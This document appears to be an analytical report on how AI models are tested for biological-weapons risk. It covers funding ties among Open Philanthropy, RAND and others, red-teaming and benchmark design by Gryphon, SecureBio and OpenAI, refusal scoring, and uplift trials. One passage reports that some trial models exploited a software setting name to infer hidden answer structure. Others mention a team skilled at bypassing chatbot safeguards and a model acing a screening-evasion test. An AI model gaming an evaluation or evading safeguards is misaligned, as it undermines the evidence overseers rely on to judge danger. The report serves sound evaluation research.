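The four Hopkins grants total $50.1 million, more than Sloan spent on its entire biosecurity program (without adjusting for inflation). RAND's grants in the table total $41 million. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, which compiles American tax filings, shows that Good Ventures supplied $39.3 million of the $50.0 million in grants RAND received from 2020 to 2024. Those filings leave out government contracts, which pay for most of RAND's work, so RAND as a whole depends on Open Philanthropy much less than its work on AI and biology probably does.

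Open Philanthropy also supports organizations less obviously part of the same network. It lists $4.0 million in general support for the test writers at SecureBio and $4.6 million in 2025 for the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

The RAND gifts became a political issue in the autumn of 2023. Politico reported in October that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. It also reported that in April, the month of the first RAND gift, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott had circulated a detailed proposal to license advanced AI systems. Alstott said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. He described it as "not a RAND report" and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday replied that the proposal was not yet final and that RAND's guidelines prevent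 any funder from influencing its analysis.

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. It required developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety-test results to the government, including any tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the computing threshold for reporting was a thousandth of the threshold for other models.

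In December, Politico reported that RAND researchers had been "a driving force" behind these requirements, according to a summary reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role in Biden's AI order* (2023). Politico's *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023) described a wave of concern inside RAND. At a staff meeting in October, one employee worried that the connection to Open Philanthropy could damage RAND's reputation for rigor and objectivity, according to CryptoRank. Liberty Nation quoted an AI researcher outside this internal dispute, who complained that RAND had gone from giving technical help to running an "influence operation" by recommending key provisions itself.

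Hiday acknowledged that RAND staff had helped draft the order. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) reported his defense that RAND exists to research important topics and share what it learns. That defense doesn't answer the employee's worry about where the money came from.

Later statements confirm that RAND was involved but leave the extent unclear. A hostile letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, posted by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), says that days before Biden signed the order, Matheny openly admitted RAND had helped draft it, and that a spokesperson later said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND has since told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order. These statements could all be true if his staff did the work. President Trump revoked the order on January 20,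 2025, so the reporting rules lasted less than fifteen months.

Researchers at an organization funded by Open Philanthropy helped write federal policy, but the episode doesn't show that the funder told them what to recommend. Matheny and Alstott had worked in the Biden White House before the gifts and already had contacts there. The proposal was detailed enough to show 40 staffers by mid-April, so work on it had probably begun before that month's gift.

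### Did funders choose the topics?

Funders steered the field to a considerable extent. According to Open Philanthropy's account of the 2017 Hopkins grant, the center gave global catastrophic risks a lower priority than Open Philanthropy did. Under the grant, the center planned to devote about a third of its total funding and staff time to those risks, and Open Philanthropy planned to help it prioritize projects. Center staff reviewed this account before publication, so they presumably thought it fair.

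The NTI grant worked in a similar way. According to Open Philanthropy's *Nuclear Threat Initiative* (2017), Jaime Yassif, then at the funder, commented on NTI's proposed budget and project notes. The funder did not expect NTI to become as focused on catastrophic risks as Open Philanthropy was, but it did expect a "moderate level of engagement". Yassif investigated both 2017 grants, but her colleague Claire Zabel investigated the $1.9 million grant that paid for Yassif's own projects at NTI, which avoided the most obvious conflict of interest. Yassif had still helped set the funder's priorities and was now carrying them out at a grantee.

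RAND had more formal freedom, because Matheny could spend the gifts as he wished. He chose to put $14 million into biosecurity. But Open Philanthropy knew his interests when it made the gifts, and praised his past work on technology and security. A funder can influence research topics through its choice of recipient, without attaching conditions.

### Did they shape the conclusions?

The evidence that money steered the field's findings is much weaker. In January 2024 RAND published its experiment with Gryphon, which found no statistically significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without a chatbot. The result did not support the worry about catastrophic AI risk, which Open Philanthropy takes very seriously, even though Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million the year before. This counts against the idea that Open Philanthropy dictates findings,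 though one study is only limited evidence about a whole field.

Open Philanthropy also valued less alarming work. Its list of the Hopkins center's most valuable past projects included a 2015 survey in which experts disagreed considerably about the likelihood of a bioterrorist attack.

Funding can still change a field's conclusions without changing any expert's opinion. For example, ten equally able experts might be evenly split on whether a risk is serious. If a funder pays four of the worried experts and one doubter to study it full-time, while the others go back to their usual jobs, most new papers will come from worried authors, even though every author is honest and expert opinion is still evenly split.

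There are some signs of this kind of selection. Open Philanthropy wrote that it looked for biosecurity groups that shared some of its priorities. According to Politico, a 2022 document about its AI fellowships said Open Philanthropy would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it welcomed "ideological diversity". The organization that now runs the fellowships says it does not screen applicants for their views on long-term AI risks. RAND's null result can't settle whether selection has biased the field, because selection affects who gets to ask the questions. A better test would compare how funded and unfunded specialists judge the same evidence.

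### Would the experts have done the work anyway?

The Hopkins center and NTI had already wanted to do much of the work that Open Philanthropy funded. Hopkins was calling for more biodefense before Open Philanthropy existed, and NTI had worked on biological threats since its founding. NTI said its $6 million grant would significantly expand that work. At Hopkins, about $1.5 million a year was meant to pay for employees' time so that they could turn down projects they considered less important. The Hopkins grant therefore gave them more freedom from the government's priorities, but it also moved part of their effort toward Open Philanthropy's.

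It is less clear whether the money steered the field toward AI. Open Philanthropy didn't mention AI when it explained its 2017 grants to Hopkins and NTI. The Hopkins center started speaking publicly about AI in late 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, when governments and companies were asking for advice. The grants paid for staff who were ready to respond, but the release of capable chatbots explains the timing better than the grants do.

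### When the developer pays for the test

A developer that hires an outside tester has a more direct stake in the result than a foundation usually does, because a worrying result can delay a product or force the company to add expensive safeguards. When Anthropic hired Gryphon to red-team its models, it was paying for a test of its own product. A contractor may hope for repeat business, and it needs the client's permission to use an unreleased model. Rating agencies face a similar conflict when bond issuers pay them to rate their bonds.

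Control over publication can matter as much as payment, even when testers are honest. Suppose a model poses a real danger, and each of four independent testers has a 30 percent chance of missing it. The chance that at least one of them reports nothing wrong is 76 percent. If the developer can publish that report and keep the others private, the public will usually see a reassuring result.

Financial interests can also favor findings of danger. Contractors can sell more tests if the danger looks serious, and a developer may welcome either a reputation for building powerful models or rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply with it. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, answered that such rules would burden the largest developers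 and spare smaller ones. An outsider who knows only that a developer paid for a test therefore can't tell whether the result is more likely to overstate or understate the danger.

Philanthropic support for SecureBio shows that tests can be funded without the developer's money, but Open Philanthropy has also had ties to developers. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. When Politico published its October 2023 article, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on Anthropic's board and Matheny was a trustee of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Muehlhauser later recommended the May 2025 gift to RAND. Moskovitz has promised to put any returns into philanthropy, Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and RAND called Matheny "financially disinterested". Those answers address personal profit, but people who help govern a company may still judge it more kindly or share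 its view of which dangers matter.

Foundations publish many of their grants, while developers rarely disclose what they pay testers or what the contracts allow testers to say. The conflict of interest would be smaller if someone other than the developer chose and paid the tester, and if the tester could publish without the developer's approval. Government institutes can meet the first condition because taxpayers fund them, but they usually need the developer's agreement to test a model before its release.

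## What part do biosecurity specialists play in designing and reading the tests?

Outside specialists write many of the questions that AI developers use to test their models, and developers often compare the models' scores with specialists' own. Specialists have much less say over what developers do with the results. Gryphon's work for Anthropic in 2023 is a well-documented early example of such work. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026, show how the work has changed since.

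### Gryphon's questions for Anthropic

According to Casagrande, when Gryphon red-teamed Anthropic's models, its own staff wrote several dozen questions about knowledge that an attacker would need and might lack. The questions covered every stage of an attack, from choosing a biological agent to achieving the intended effect. Because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, Gryphon asked each one at least ten times.

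The models often made mistakes or invented facts, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time, and some critical questions nearly every time. One team member, who had done postdoctoral research in a laboratory that studies a virus capable of causing a pandemic, found that the models could troubleshoot common problems with the virus at the level of a postdoctoral researcher.

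Gryphon also worked with developers to test versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier. It asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, and the simulated older models did significantly worse. Casagrande took this as a sign that the next generation would make fewer mistakes. He wrote that a study a year earlier would probably have found the risk low, and that models that could truly help an attacker might be available by the following year.

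At the workshops that Gryphon later held for Anthropic, the biosecurity experts considered much more than weapons that kill people. Their list also included ecosystem collapse, damage to industries that depend on biology, and the recovery of information removed from sensitive scientific documents. Casagrande hoped the list would stop developers from taking too narrow a view.

### What the answers could show

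Ten attempts give only a rough idea of how reliable a model is. If a model answers correctly five times out of ten, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 24 to 76 percent. Casagrande's wording leaves open whether Gryphon asked each of the dozen or so questions 10,000 times or divided 10,000 attempts among them. Either would be enough to compare versions, since the margin of error on one question would be about 1 point in the first case and about 4 points in the second.

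A model that is right only some of the time is more useful to an expert, who can spot its mistakes, than to a novice. If a plan had ten steps and the model had an 80 percent chance of giving correct advice on each, someone who couldn't recognize mistakes would get correct advice on all ten about 11 percent of the time. Gryphon's scientists could recognize mistakes, so their finding that the models were accurate "at least sometimes" is better evidence of what the models could get right than of what a novice would have learned from them.

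The red-teaming had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether a search engine or a library would have helped an attacker as much. RAND and Gryphon ran their planning experiment to address that question. The test of simulated older models is good evidence that answers to its questions had improved, but the forecast for the next year only extended the trend. Casagrande's statement also gives no score at which Anthropic would have had to act.

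Gryphon's specialists may have kept their role as judges after Deloitte acquired the firm. In 2025 Anthropic had groups of eight to ten people spend up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon, some with help from a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025).

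### One exam, from threat model to release

OpenAI's tests of Astra include the steps missing from Casagrande's account. The threat models in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, include two main attackers, a novice who wants to make a known pathogen and an expert who wants to make a new one. OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as High if it could meaningfully help the novice. It reserves a higher level, Critical, for a model that could help the expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or that could do the whole job without human intervention.

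OpenAI chose these attackers itself, with advice from specialists on the obstacles each would face. It also wrote three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker, and asked selected outsiders to comment on them. It keeps the scenarios private in case they help someone plan an attack. Its tests concentrate on biology rather than chemistry because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, a reason based on severity rather than likelihood.

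OpenAI assumes that one of a novice's main obstacles is laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and can't fully get from written instructions. All four of its exams for the High level therefore test practical know-how. An evaluator who started from the Johns Hopkins center's list of capabilities, which focuses on new and revived pandemic viruses, would probably have chosen different exams.

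SecureBio wrote one of the four tests. Virologists who had doctorates, or were close to finishing them, wrote and reviewed the test's 322 questions. Each question describes a laboratory problem and offers four to ten statements. The model must select every true statement and no false ones. SecureBio prefers this way of marking, which is harsh. Assuming independent errors, someone who judged each statement correctly 80 percent of the time would get full marks on a five-statement question only about a third of the time.

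SecureBio also supplied the human baseline by giving the exam to 36 virology experts, who averaged 22.1 percent. OpenAI then decided that the model had to beat an expert at the 80th percentile. It estimated that expert's score at 31 percent, based on SecureBio's figure for the 78th percentile. Astra scored 55.8 percent.

Astra passed OpenAI's mark on three of the four exams. On the fourth, which asks how to repair published laboratory procedures, it scored 41 percent against a mark of 54. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution, and said that laboratory studies with people might eventually change that conclusion. Its caution is reasonable, since no exam score can establish how much a novice could do with the model's help.

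The Safety Advisory Group, an internal OpenAI body, then advised that the company's safeguards were sufficient for a public launch, and OpenAI's leadership made the decision. SecureBio's virologists had decided the exam's questions and how to mark the answers. OpenAI controlled the choice of attacker, the pass mark, the interpretation of the score and the release.

### When the model refuses to answer

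A model trained to refuse dangerous requests also refuses some exam questions, and whoever scores the exam has to decide how to count the refusals. The problem is clearest in a set of 60 multiple-choice questions that OpenAI built with Gryphon. They cover five stages of making a biological threat and are meant to be obscure to anyone without laboratory experience or contacts in the field. The pass mark is 80 percent, the score a person would get by always choosing the experts' most common answer.

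Astra scored 63.3 percent, or 38 correct answers. OpenAI also reported a score of 90 percent, which counts every refusal and deliberately incomplete answer as correct. The difference implies that Astra withheld a full answer on about 16 questions. Guessing at random on those would have added about four correct answers and raised its score to 70 percent, still below the mark. It would have passed with 86 percent if it had done as well on them as on the rest.

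OpenAI used the 90 percent figure, the cautious choice. It could have avoided the problem by testing a version without refusal training, as it does for its Critical tests. The choice of figure didn't affect Astra's classification, since the model had already passed two other exams without adjustment. But for a model near the pass mark, the developer's choice of figure could decide the outcome.

SecureBio handles refusals differently. It leaves out the questions a model refuses and calculates the score from the rest, which gave Astra 57.8 percent on the virology exam. OpenAI's own figures for the same exam were 55.8 percent before adjustment and 63.1 percent after. An outsider comparing two companies' models could easily mistake a gap of this size for a difference in ability.

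OpenAI is considering retiring the Gryphon questions because recent models may have reached the highest scores the set can usefully measure. It has the same concern about its exam on unpublished laboratory procedures. To create that exam, scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had personally used and made up three realistic errors for each. Twelve other experts took it to provide the baseline. With so few people, the pass mark, set at the 80th percentile, depends on roughly the third- and fourth-best scores, so a slightly different group could have moved it noticeably.

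### Outside testers in the September 2026 releases

Several outside organizations contributed to the biological tests of Astra, including the nonprofit FutureHouse, which builds AI for science, and the biotechnology companies Dyno Therapeutics and Velocity Bio.

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Who wrote it or supplied the data | Who ran it | Where the pass mark came from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | SecureBio | OpenAI, and SecureBio separately | OpenAI, using the scores of 36 virologists |
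| Repairing published procedures | FutureHouse, adapted by OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, using the scores of 19 scientists |
| Tacit knowledge | OpenAI and Gryphon | OpenAI | OpenAI, using experts' most common answers |
| Repairing unpublished procedures | Scientists with doctorates | OpenAI | OpenAI, using the scores of 12 experts |
| Four prediction tasks for the Critical level | Dyno Therapeutics, Velocity Bio and academic researchers | OpenAI | OpenAI, after consulting outside experts |
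| Further knowledge, agent and refusal tests | SecureBio | SecureBio | No pass mark reported |

Of these organizations, only Gryphon came out of post-2001 biodefense, and its questions may soon no longer be used. SecureBio now has the largest outside role. On its agent tasks, Astra reproduced published biological AI models at 83 percent of their reported performance, compared with 69 percent for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also gave the first answer SecureBio had seen earn full marks on a test of evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio's experts then reviewed the answer and raised doubts about its efficiency and reliability that an automatic score alone would have missed, so it was unclear whether the method would work in practice.

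Outside testers work within limits that the developer sets. SecureBio had access to two early versions of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026. The model beat every human expert on SecureBio's fixed exams, but results on agent tasks were less conclusive. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* thanks OpenAI's team for "the opportunity" to test the later model. A tester that depends on invitations and has about a week can run exams it has already built but would struggle to design a new one for a model that does something unexpected.

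Anthropic assessed the biological risk of Claude Opus 5.5 itself and released the model the same month. According to the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known biological and chemical weapons (a level it calls CB-1) but not with new ones (CB-2). It found only modest differences from its earlier Claude Mythos 5.1, and several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2 remained. The card's summary of this decision names no outside tester.

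Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists Frontier Design and METR among the external evaluators but does not say what each one tested. METR is a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, and METR (2026) says its work on this model concerned AI research, not biology. It had ten business days of access and received no payment. METR drafted the summary of its findings, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR also says it did not set out to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold.

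### Common rules for reporting

Specialists have also tried to influence the tests by setting standards for how developers report them. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting checklist for chemical and biological benchmarks after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. A developer following it would give the number of questions, the model version tested, the human baseline and the results that would rule a danger in or out. Two of the eight authors work at SecureBio, so some of the people who write the tests also helped write the checklist.

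The checklist begins with the threat model. A developer whose exam is meant to measure danger from novices has to say so and name the capability the exam covers. For example, it might describe a novice with little laboratory experience who is trying to make a known pathogen, and explain that the questions test whether the model could help when an experiment fails. A reader could then ask whether difficulty with troubleshooting is what stops such a person, which a score of 56 percent on a virology exam would not allow on its own.

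The Astra card does much of this, but it doesn't show whether the experts it consulted disagreed. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report notable disagreements over how to interpret the results. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts about three of its Critical pass marks but gives only one number for each, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed or the number is the middle of a wide range.

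McCaslin and colleagues say that their standard covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the tests themselves, so a well-reported test can still be a bad one. They also accept that some details are too dangerous to publish. They suggest that the developer give those details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in its report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025), which compares recent releases with the standard, notes that several developers already share many details with particular outside organizations. Those organizations may therefore be much better informed than the public.

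The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organization, are trying to make test results comparable across countries. In 2026 they set up a working group of people who develop or run biological tests of AI models in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, with technical advice from SecureBio. NTI says the group will compare published methods, agree on terms and propose voluntary rules on the minimum that every report should include. The group also aims to distinguish what a test establishes about a model's ability from what it suggests about the risk of an attack, and will examine how different thresholds for action affect how results are used.

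RAND's researchers have approached the same problem differently, by running sets of biology questions on models from several developers, so that differences in how each company tests its own products don't distort the comparison. This benchmarking can show which models answer biology questions better and how quickly scores are rising. It has less influence on a particular release, because RAND can usually test a model only once it is on the market. OpenAI's account of its biological tests of Astra doesn't mention RAND.

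### Who sets the thresholds?

Developers set the thresholds, and specialists supply evidence and advice. Each threshold is part of the developer's own policy, which the developer can rewrite. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's policy.

Specialists probably have the most influence over thresholds where no human baseline exists. At the Critical level, OpenAI has no expert exam scores to use as a baseline. It asks the model to predict laboratory results, such as how changes to a human protein affect its function, and relies on judgment to decide what score would be worrying. OpenAI says setting a threshold is "difficult" for three of the four tasks. It calls its thresholds preliminary and expects to change them.

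These judgments can change whether a model passes a test. On the task from Dyno Therapeutics, Astra's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the real results, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. OpenAI had set the mark at 0.600 after taking advice from inside and outside the company. Astra would have passed a mark of 0.500. OpenAI might still have decided against calling the model Critical, because it fell much further short on the other three tasks, but it could not have said that Astra had missed every mark.

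Expert surveys also can't catch every fault in a test. OpenAI based the pass mark for one of its earlier Critical tests partly on a survey of 20 independent experts. It later found, from records of the model's work, that some trial versions of the model had worked out from the name of a software setting that each question had a single right answer, which the test was supposed to hide. OpenAI has now retired the test. Outsiders who saw only the questions and the final score would have had little chance of noticing the fault.

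OpenAI also brought 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders together for two days to discuss the Critical level. They helped it define the obstacles an expert attacker would face and choose tests for those obstacles. Three years earlier, Gryphon's workshops had similarly helped Anthropic choose which harms to consider. Advice at this stage can have a lasting effect, because a developer is unlikely to test for a danger that its threat model leaves out. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, describe a related effort to move from testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether it "meaningfully" expands harmful capabilities. If developers adopt the newer tests, SecureBio will have changed what they count as evidence of danger, even though it did not set a threshold.

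Developers can also set specialists' findings aside. SecureBio tests whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, and it reports that the best models refuse more than 90 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66 percent. Astra refused 83 percent with its safeguards on, but it also refused nearly 5 percent of harmless requests, up from 1 percent. OpenAI released both models. SecureBio had not presented 90 percent as a minimum for release, and it noted that the answers models do give vary in risk. But OpenAI describes no arrangement that would let an outside tester enforce such a minimum by blocking a launch.

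Leaving the decision with the developer is defensible, despite its financial interest in the release, because it knows its safeguards best and can act quickly if they fail. The developer may also involve specialists in the decision. OpenAI says its own subject-matter experts helped set the marks for the tests it has retired. It doesn't name them in that statement, so readers can't tell whether any came from biodefense.

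## What did the experiments on AI help find, and how were they read?

In 2023, researchers began running uplift trials, which test how much AI helps people with a task. The first trials used written attack plans, and later ones moved into real laboratories. Researchers found that AI helped a lot with computer tasks, but its benefit at the laboratory bench was small or too uncertain to measure.

A classroom exercise at MIT started the discussion. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, recounts that within an hour chatbots had suggested candidate pandemic pathogens and ways to obtain them. It was still unclear whether the internet alone would have been as useful.

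### RAND's exercise on paper

RAND and Gryphon tested this in the summer of 2023, and RAND published the final results in January 2024 in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest. Working in teams of three, 45 researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon, played the part of attackers. The main experiment used twelve teams and four invented scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. For each scenario, one team planned an attack with only the internet, and two other teams also had a chatbot, one using model A and the other model B. RAND has not named the models.

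Each team had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan. Nobody did any laboratory work. Eight judges then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Four judged whether the biology would work, and four judged whether the operation would. Two of the eight worked at RAND and two at Gryphon. Each judge first scored the plans alone. The judges then met for two days to hear the reasons behind the lowest and highest scores, and scored the plans again.

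Mouton and colleagues calculated a plan's overall score by multiplying its biology and operations scores and taking the square root. A plan with 3 for each gets 3.0, while one with 5 and 1 gets only 2.2, because an attack needs both parts to work.

| Average score (1 to 9) | Internet only | With model A | With model B | Both models combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.13 | 3.38 |
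| Operations | 3.06 | 3.94 | 2.81 | 3.38 |
| Overall | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 | 3.30 |

The teams with a chatbot did slightly worse overall, by 0.22 points, but the difference was not statistically significant. If chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64 percent of the time (p = 0.64), and researchers usually require a figure below 5 percent. None of the plans scored in the range that the judges would have called satisfactory.

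Twelve teams were too few to rule out a small effect. The published team scores give a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.25 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better. But even a gain of 0.8 would have raised the average plan only from 3.5 to 4.3, which still means a plan with multiple flaws. The exercise is therefore fairly good evidence that the chatbots of 2023 didn't turn these teams' bad plans into good ones, but much weaker evidence about whether they helped modestly. Mouton and colleagues estimate that they would have needed ten times as many teams to detect a difference as small as the one they saw.

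Who was on a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. Three extra teams, all with chatbots, worked on one of the scenarios. Two of them had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15. The third team was skilled at getting around chatbots' safeguards and had the highest score, 5.24. Mouton and colleagues attribute that score to the team's careful reading of published research, not to its chatbot. The score may also be too high, because only four judges rated the plan and they skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

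The safeguards affected the results. Model A refused so many questions that its users often went back to Google. Model B answered more readily, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. One team said its model "just saves time". The exercise tested commercial chatbots with their refusals in place, and an attacker with an unrestricted model might have got more help.

### Two accounts of the same exercise

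In his written statement to senators in December 2023, Casagrande reported that groups with a chatbot planned the operational side of an attack "significantly better" than groups without one. He found no significant difference on the scientific side, and he called the finding preliminary because there were so few teams. But the final results show no significant difference on either side. For both models combined, the operational gain was 0.31 points (p = 0.41).

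He used "significantly" for the operational result and "not significantly different" for the scientific one in the same sentence, which sounds like a statistical claim. He may have meant only that the improvement was large.

It is also possible that he was describing model A alone. He wrote that some teams had "a frontier LLM", in the singular (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system behind a chatbot), and the teams with model A scored 0.88 points higher on operations, with a p-value of 0.14. Comparing each of those teams with the internet team on the same scenario lowers the p-value to about 0.10, and also testing only for improvement lowers it to about 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. An analyst with the same scores could therefore have come close to calling the result significant.

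A third possibility is that his figures came from before the judges' discussion, which lowered scores and could have lowered the chatbot teams' operational scores more than the others. However, Mouton and colleagues write that the judges mostly agreed from the start and made only modest changes.

Neither Casagrande nor Mouton and colleagues explain the discrepancy. It seems most likely to have come from an early look at model A's operational scores, but that is a guess. The final results are more reliable because they include every team's scores. A lucky result was also easy to get, because two models and two kinds of score gave four comparisons. If these were independent, at least one would have a p-value of 0.14 or lower about 45 percent of the time by chance alone.

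Senators heard the more alarming version first, from the biodefense contractor Gryphon. That fits the suspicion that such specialists overstate danger, but Gryphon also supplied 18 of the 45 planners and two of the judges for a study that found no measurable effect. Casagrande also told the senators that the chatbots may have made too many errors to support a scientific program with many steps, or that the researchers may not yet have known how to get the best from them. The success of the team that was good at handling chatbots is some evidence against the second explanation, since that team did well without relying on its model.

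### OpenAI's trial and a pilot at Los Alamos

OpenAI published a larger trial a few days after RAND's, at the end of January 2024. Chan and colleagues report that its 100 participants used either GPT-4 and the internet or the internet alone. GPT-4 made answers about creating a biological threat at most mildly more accurate, and the improvement wasn't statistically significant. Like RAND's exercise, the trial tested finding information and planning, not carrying out the plans. A sample of 100 can easily miss a moderate effect.

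*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's much smaller planning trials in 2025 showed notable uplift and contributed to the company's decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could improve people's hands-on laboratory work. Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government weapons laboratory, recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to carry out a harmless but fairly complex procedure with bacteria over three days. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's ChatGPT o1.

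Three of the five people with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in favor of the AI group would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The results after a second attempt are less clear. Romero-Severson and colleagues give totals of four out of five with AI and three out of five without, but they write that only one more person without AI succeeded on the second attempt, which would bring that total to two. Staff also helped people who got stuck, so the success rates are probably higher than novices would have achieved alone.

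The pilot is more useful for what the observers saw. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could use video and audio kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The later version solved that problem, but its long answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should concentrate on describing how AI helps rather than aim for statistical significance, because people vary too much. Close observation can find problems that a success rate doesn't show, but a developer also needs to know how much a model helps, and a study of ten people can't establish that.

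### Novices in a laboratory for eight weeks

The largest laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access to the internet only. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

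The participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told them what to achieve but not how. Participants had to choose their own supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they couldn't ask other people for help. The models ran without the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous biological requests, so this trial avoided one of the problems in RAND's exercise.

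The preregistered main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference wasn't statistically significant, and a significant result was very unlikely with so few successes. Two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead.

Other measures mostly favored AI. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at keeping human cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results are weaker evidence than the main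 measure because the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the greater likelihood of a chance result, and people who attend nearly every session may differ from those who drop out.

The AI models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone do it. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Participants who used the models more did no better in the cell task than those who used them less.

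In a companion study, specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both how well novices would do without AI and how much AI would help them. Such forecasts have rarely been checked against an outcome. The error here was in the direction that critics of the field would expect, but this was only one set of forecasts about one trial.

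### Why the interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95 percent probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95 percent credible interval).

A value of 1 would mean that AI made no difference. Suppose 20 out of 100 novices would succeed at a task with only the internet. With AI, about 15 would succeed at the low end of the interval, about 28 at the central estimate and 52 at the high end. The laboratory results are compatible with all three, including the low end, where AI would hinder novices. The statistical model gives an 85.5 percent probability that AI helped at all.

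The interval is wide mainly because so few people succeeded at the harder tasks, and even a large trial reveals little about success rates when nearly everyone fails. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group to complete the core tasks, almost three times the share that did. At the actual rate, if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it.

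The results limit how large the effect on a typical task could have been. A tenfold improvement, for example, would be very hard to reconcile with them. But the limit applies to novices using mid-2025 models in a laboratory already stocked with equipment and supplies. A real attacker would have to obtain those, join the steps together and avoid attention, none of which the trial tested. However, an attacker might also have more than eight weeks and be better at using AI.

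### A large effect on screen

The clearest evidence of uplift comes from tasks that people do entirely on a computer. Zhang and colleagues, mostly from SecureBio and Scale AI (which supplies data and tests to AI developers), gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks. Some were exam questions like those in SecureBio's virology test, while others involved programming and took up to 13 hours. The novices with AI could consult several leading models and compare the models' answers.

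AI raised the novices' average accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, a factor of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", and Chan and colleagues repeat the figure, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy. Odds compare right answers with wrong ones, so 5 percent accuracy means odds of 5 to 95. The effect is still large, and its confidence interval excludes zero benefit by a wide margin.

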